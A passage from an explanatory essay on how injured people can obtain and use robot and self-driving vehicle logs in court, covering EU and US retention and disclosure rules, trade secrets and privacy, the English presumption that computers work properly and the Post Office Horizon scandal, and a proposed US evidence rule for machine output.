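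Makers benefit from keeping good records under these routes, but the required retention periods are shorter than the time a claimant has to sue. She has three years from when she knows of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions to be kept for one year. A claimant who waits two years could still be in time to sue, but the log might already have been deleted.

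European data protection law gives her a quicker route, because the robot's video of her is personal data and she can ask for a copy without going to court. If the company no longer needs the video but she needs it for a legal claim, she can also require the company to keep it rather than delete it on its usual schedule. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, separately gives the owner of a connected product a right to the data it generates. A restaurant that leased the robot could also use this right and pass the data on.

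### Obtaining a log in the United States

American claimants have no comparable presumption, but they can demand more evidence. In federal court, once a complaint sets out a plausible claim, each side can require the other to hand over any relevant, unprivileged material, as long as it is proportionate to the case. That can include source code as well as logs. Michael Barr's team was able to examine Toyota's software because of a court case.

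Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act on lost electronic data if a party should have preserved the data for litigation but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the data cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. It may go further only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the data. In that case, it may presume that the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case outright.

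Automatic overwriting after 30 days is usually weak evidence of intent, so the American claimant might obtain only an order that lets her tell the jury about the missing log. But the maker knew that its robot had injured someone, so its duty to preserve the log probably began on the day of the collision, before any lawyer wrote to it. In Benavides v. Tesla, the judge did not find intent, and Tesla only had to reimburse the cost of retrieving the data.

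The European rule creates a presumption against a party that withholds evidence, whatever its motive. The American rule gives access to more of a company's files but reserves severe penalties for bad faith. An injured pedestrian without a well-funded law firm may benefit more from the European presumption, since she can use it without paying an expert to read the source code.

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court authorised judges to require manufacturers, sellers, operators and others who hold the data to provide "true and complete" records needed to determine the cause of a crash. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the provision covers crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance, so it may not help the family in Xinjiang.

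### Trade secrets and privacy

Makers have reasonable grounds for not publishing their logs. A full recording of a car's predictions and planned paths shows competitors how its software behaves in rare situations that may have taken years of driving to find. It can also show attackers what the software fails to detect. Publishing the video would also compromise the privacy of the people in it, most of whom have nothing to do with the dispute.

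Lawmakers have addressed the privacy concern partly by keeping some data out of the records. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which covers ordinary crash recorders, excludes the vehicle's identity, the location, the date and time, and information about the driver. These exclusions protect drivers but make it harder to match a record to a crash or to another device's clock. The United States instead limits access through the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, under which the data in a car's recorder belong to the owner or lessee, and others generally need consent, a court order or another statutory ground to retrieve them. The Act covers motor vehicles but not pavement robots.

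In comments to NHTSA, the IEEE group warned that strangers could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data, and it proposed the connector lock in IEEE 1616.1 to prevent this. A lock that only the maker can open would create a different problem, because the maker is often a party to the dispute. The group's proposal therefore keeps the data available to the owner and to anyone with a legal right to them.

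Trade secrets justify controlling who sees a log, but they are a weak reason for withholding it from everyone outside the company. An American judge can restrict confidential material to named lawyers and experts. The European Directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets courts protect secrets during and after the case. For many collisions, a few seconds of data are enough to show when the robot detected a person and when it braked. Makers have a stronger objection to disclosing the rules behind those actions, but sometimes the rules are necessary, as with those redacted in Exponent's report on Cruise.

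### Whether a court believes the log

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a statute required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed it after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the requirement was impractical and that most computer errors are easy to detect or come from wrong data entry. The older common-law presumption then applied instead.

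The Post Office scandal showed the flaw in that reasoning. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, many of them because an accounting system called Horizon, which had bugs that could create false shortfalls, showed money missing. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon's records before her trial in 2010 but did not get all she asked for. A judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that early versions of Horizon were far from robust. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds of others in 2024.

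Under the presumption, the defendant must produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might contain it. A person accused on the strength of a robot's log would be in the same position. If the log shows that an operator sent "go", the operator would need the maker's list of known bugs to suggest that the software generated the command, even if the log were tamper-evident.

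Critics have proposed earlier disclosure rather than a ban on computer evidence. In 2021 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, suggested that anyone relying on a computer's records should first disclose its known errors and how the organisation manages them. This would add little work for a well-run company, which already keeps a list of known errors.

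The Ministry of Justice collected views on the presumption in criminal cases between January and April 2025. It wanted to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device only captures, such as a photograph or a text message, because proving the reliability of every phone would overburden the courts. Robot logs do not fit this distinction neatly. The delivery robot's camera captures an image, but a neural network that may be wrong generates the list of nearby people. The wheel speed falls between the two categories, because software calculates it from a sensor reading. If a court treated the whole log as one kind of evidence, it would trust either the list too much or the image too little.

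In American federal courts, whoever offers a machine's record as evidence must show that it is what they say it is, for example by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives accurate results. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has often been enough, and a matching hash can authenticate a copy of a device's data. Authenticating a record doesn't establish that the software's conclusions were right.

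A proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to close that gap. If a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, and the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony, the output would have to pass the tests for expert evidence, including reliable methods reliably applied. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee that drafts the rules published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the rule-making timetable, it cannot take effect before December 2027. The Justice Department's representative cast the only vote against publishing it, believing the existing rule on experts was enough.

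The rule's effect on a robot's log would depend on what the party wants to prove. If a log recorded "no person detected" at the moment of a collision, the injured woman might offer the entry to show that the software missed her. Her case is that the entry is wrong, so the rule would probably not get in her way. If the maker offered the same entry to show that nobody was there, it would be relying on the network's judgement and would have to show that the network was reliable. Simulations would face the hardest test. Waymo's claim that an attentive human would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at about 14 mph is the output of a model. If the company offered it without an expert, a judge applying the rule would ask about the reaction time and starting speed behind the number before a jury heard it.
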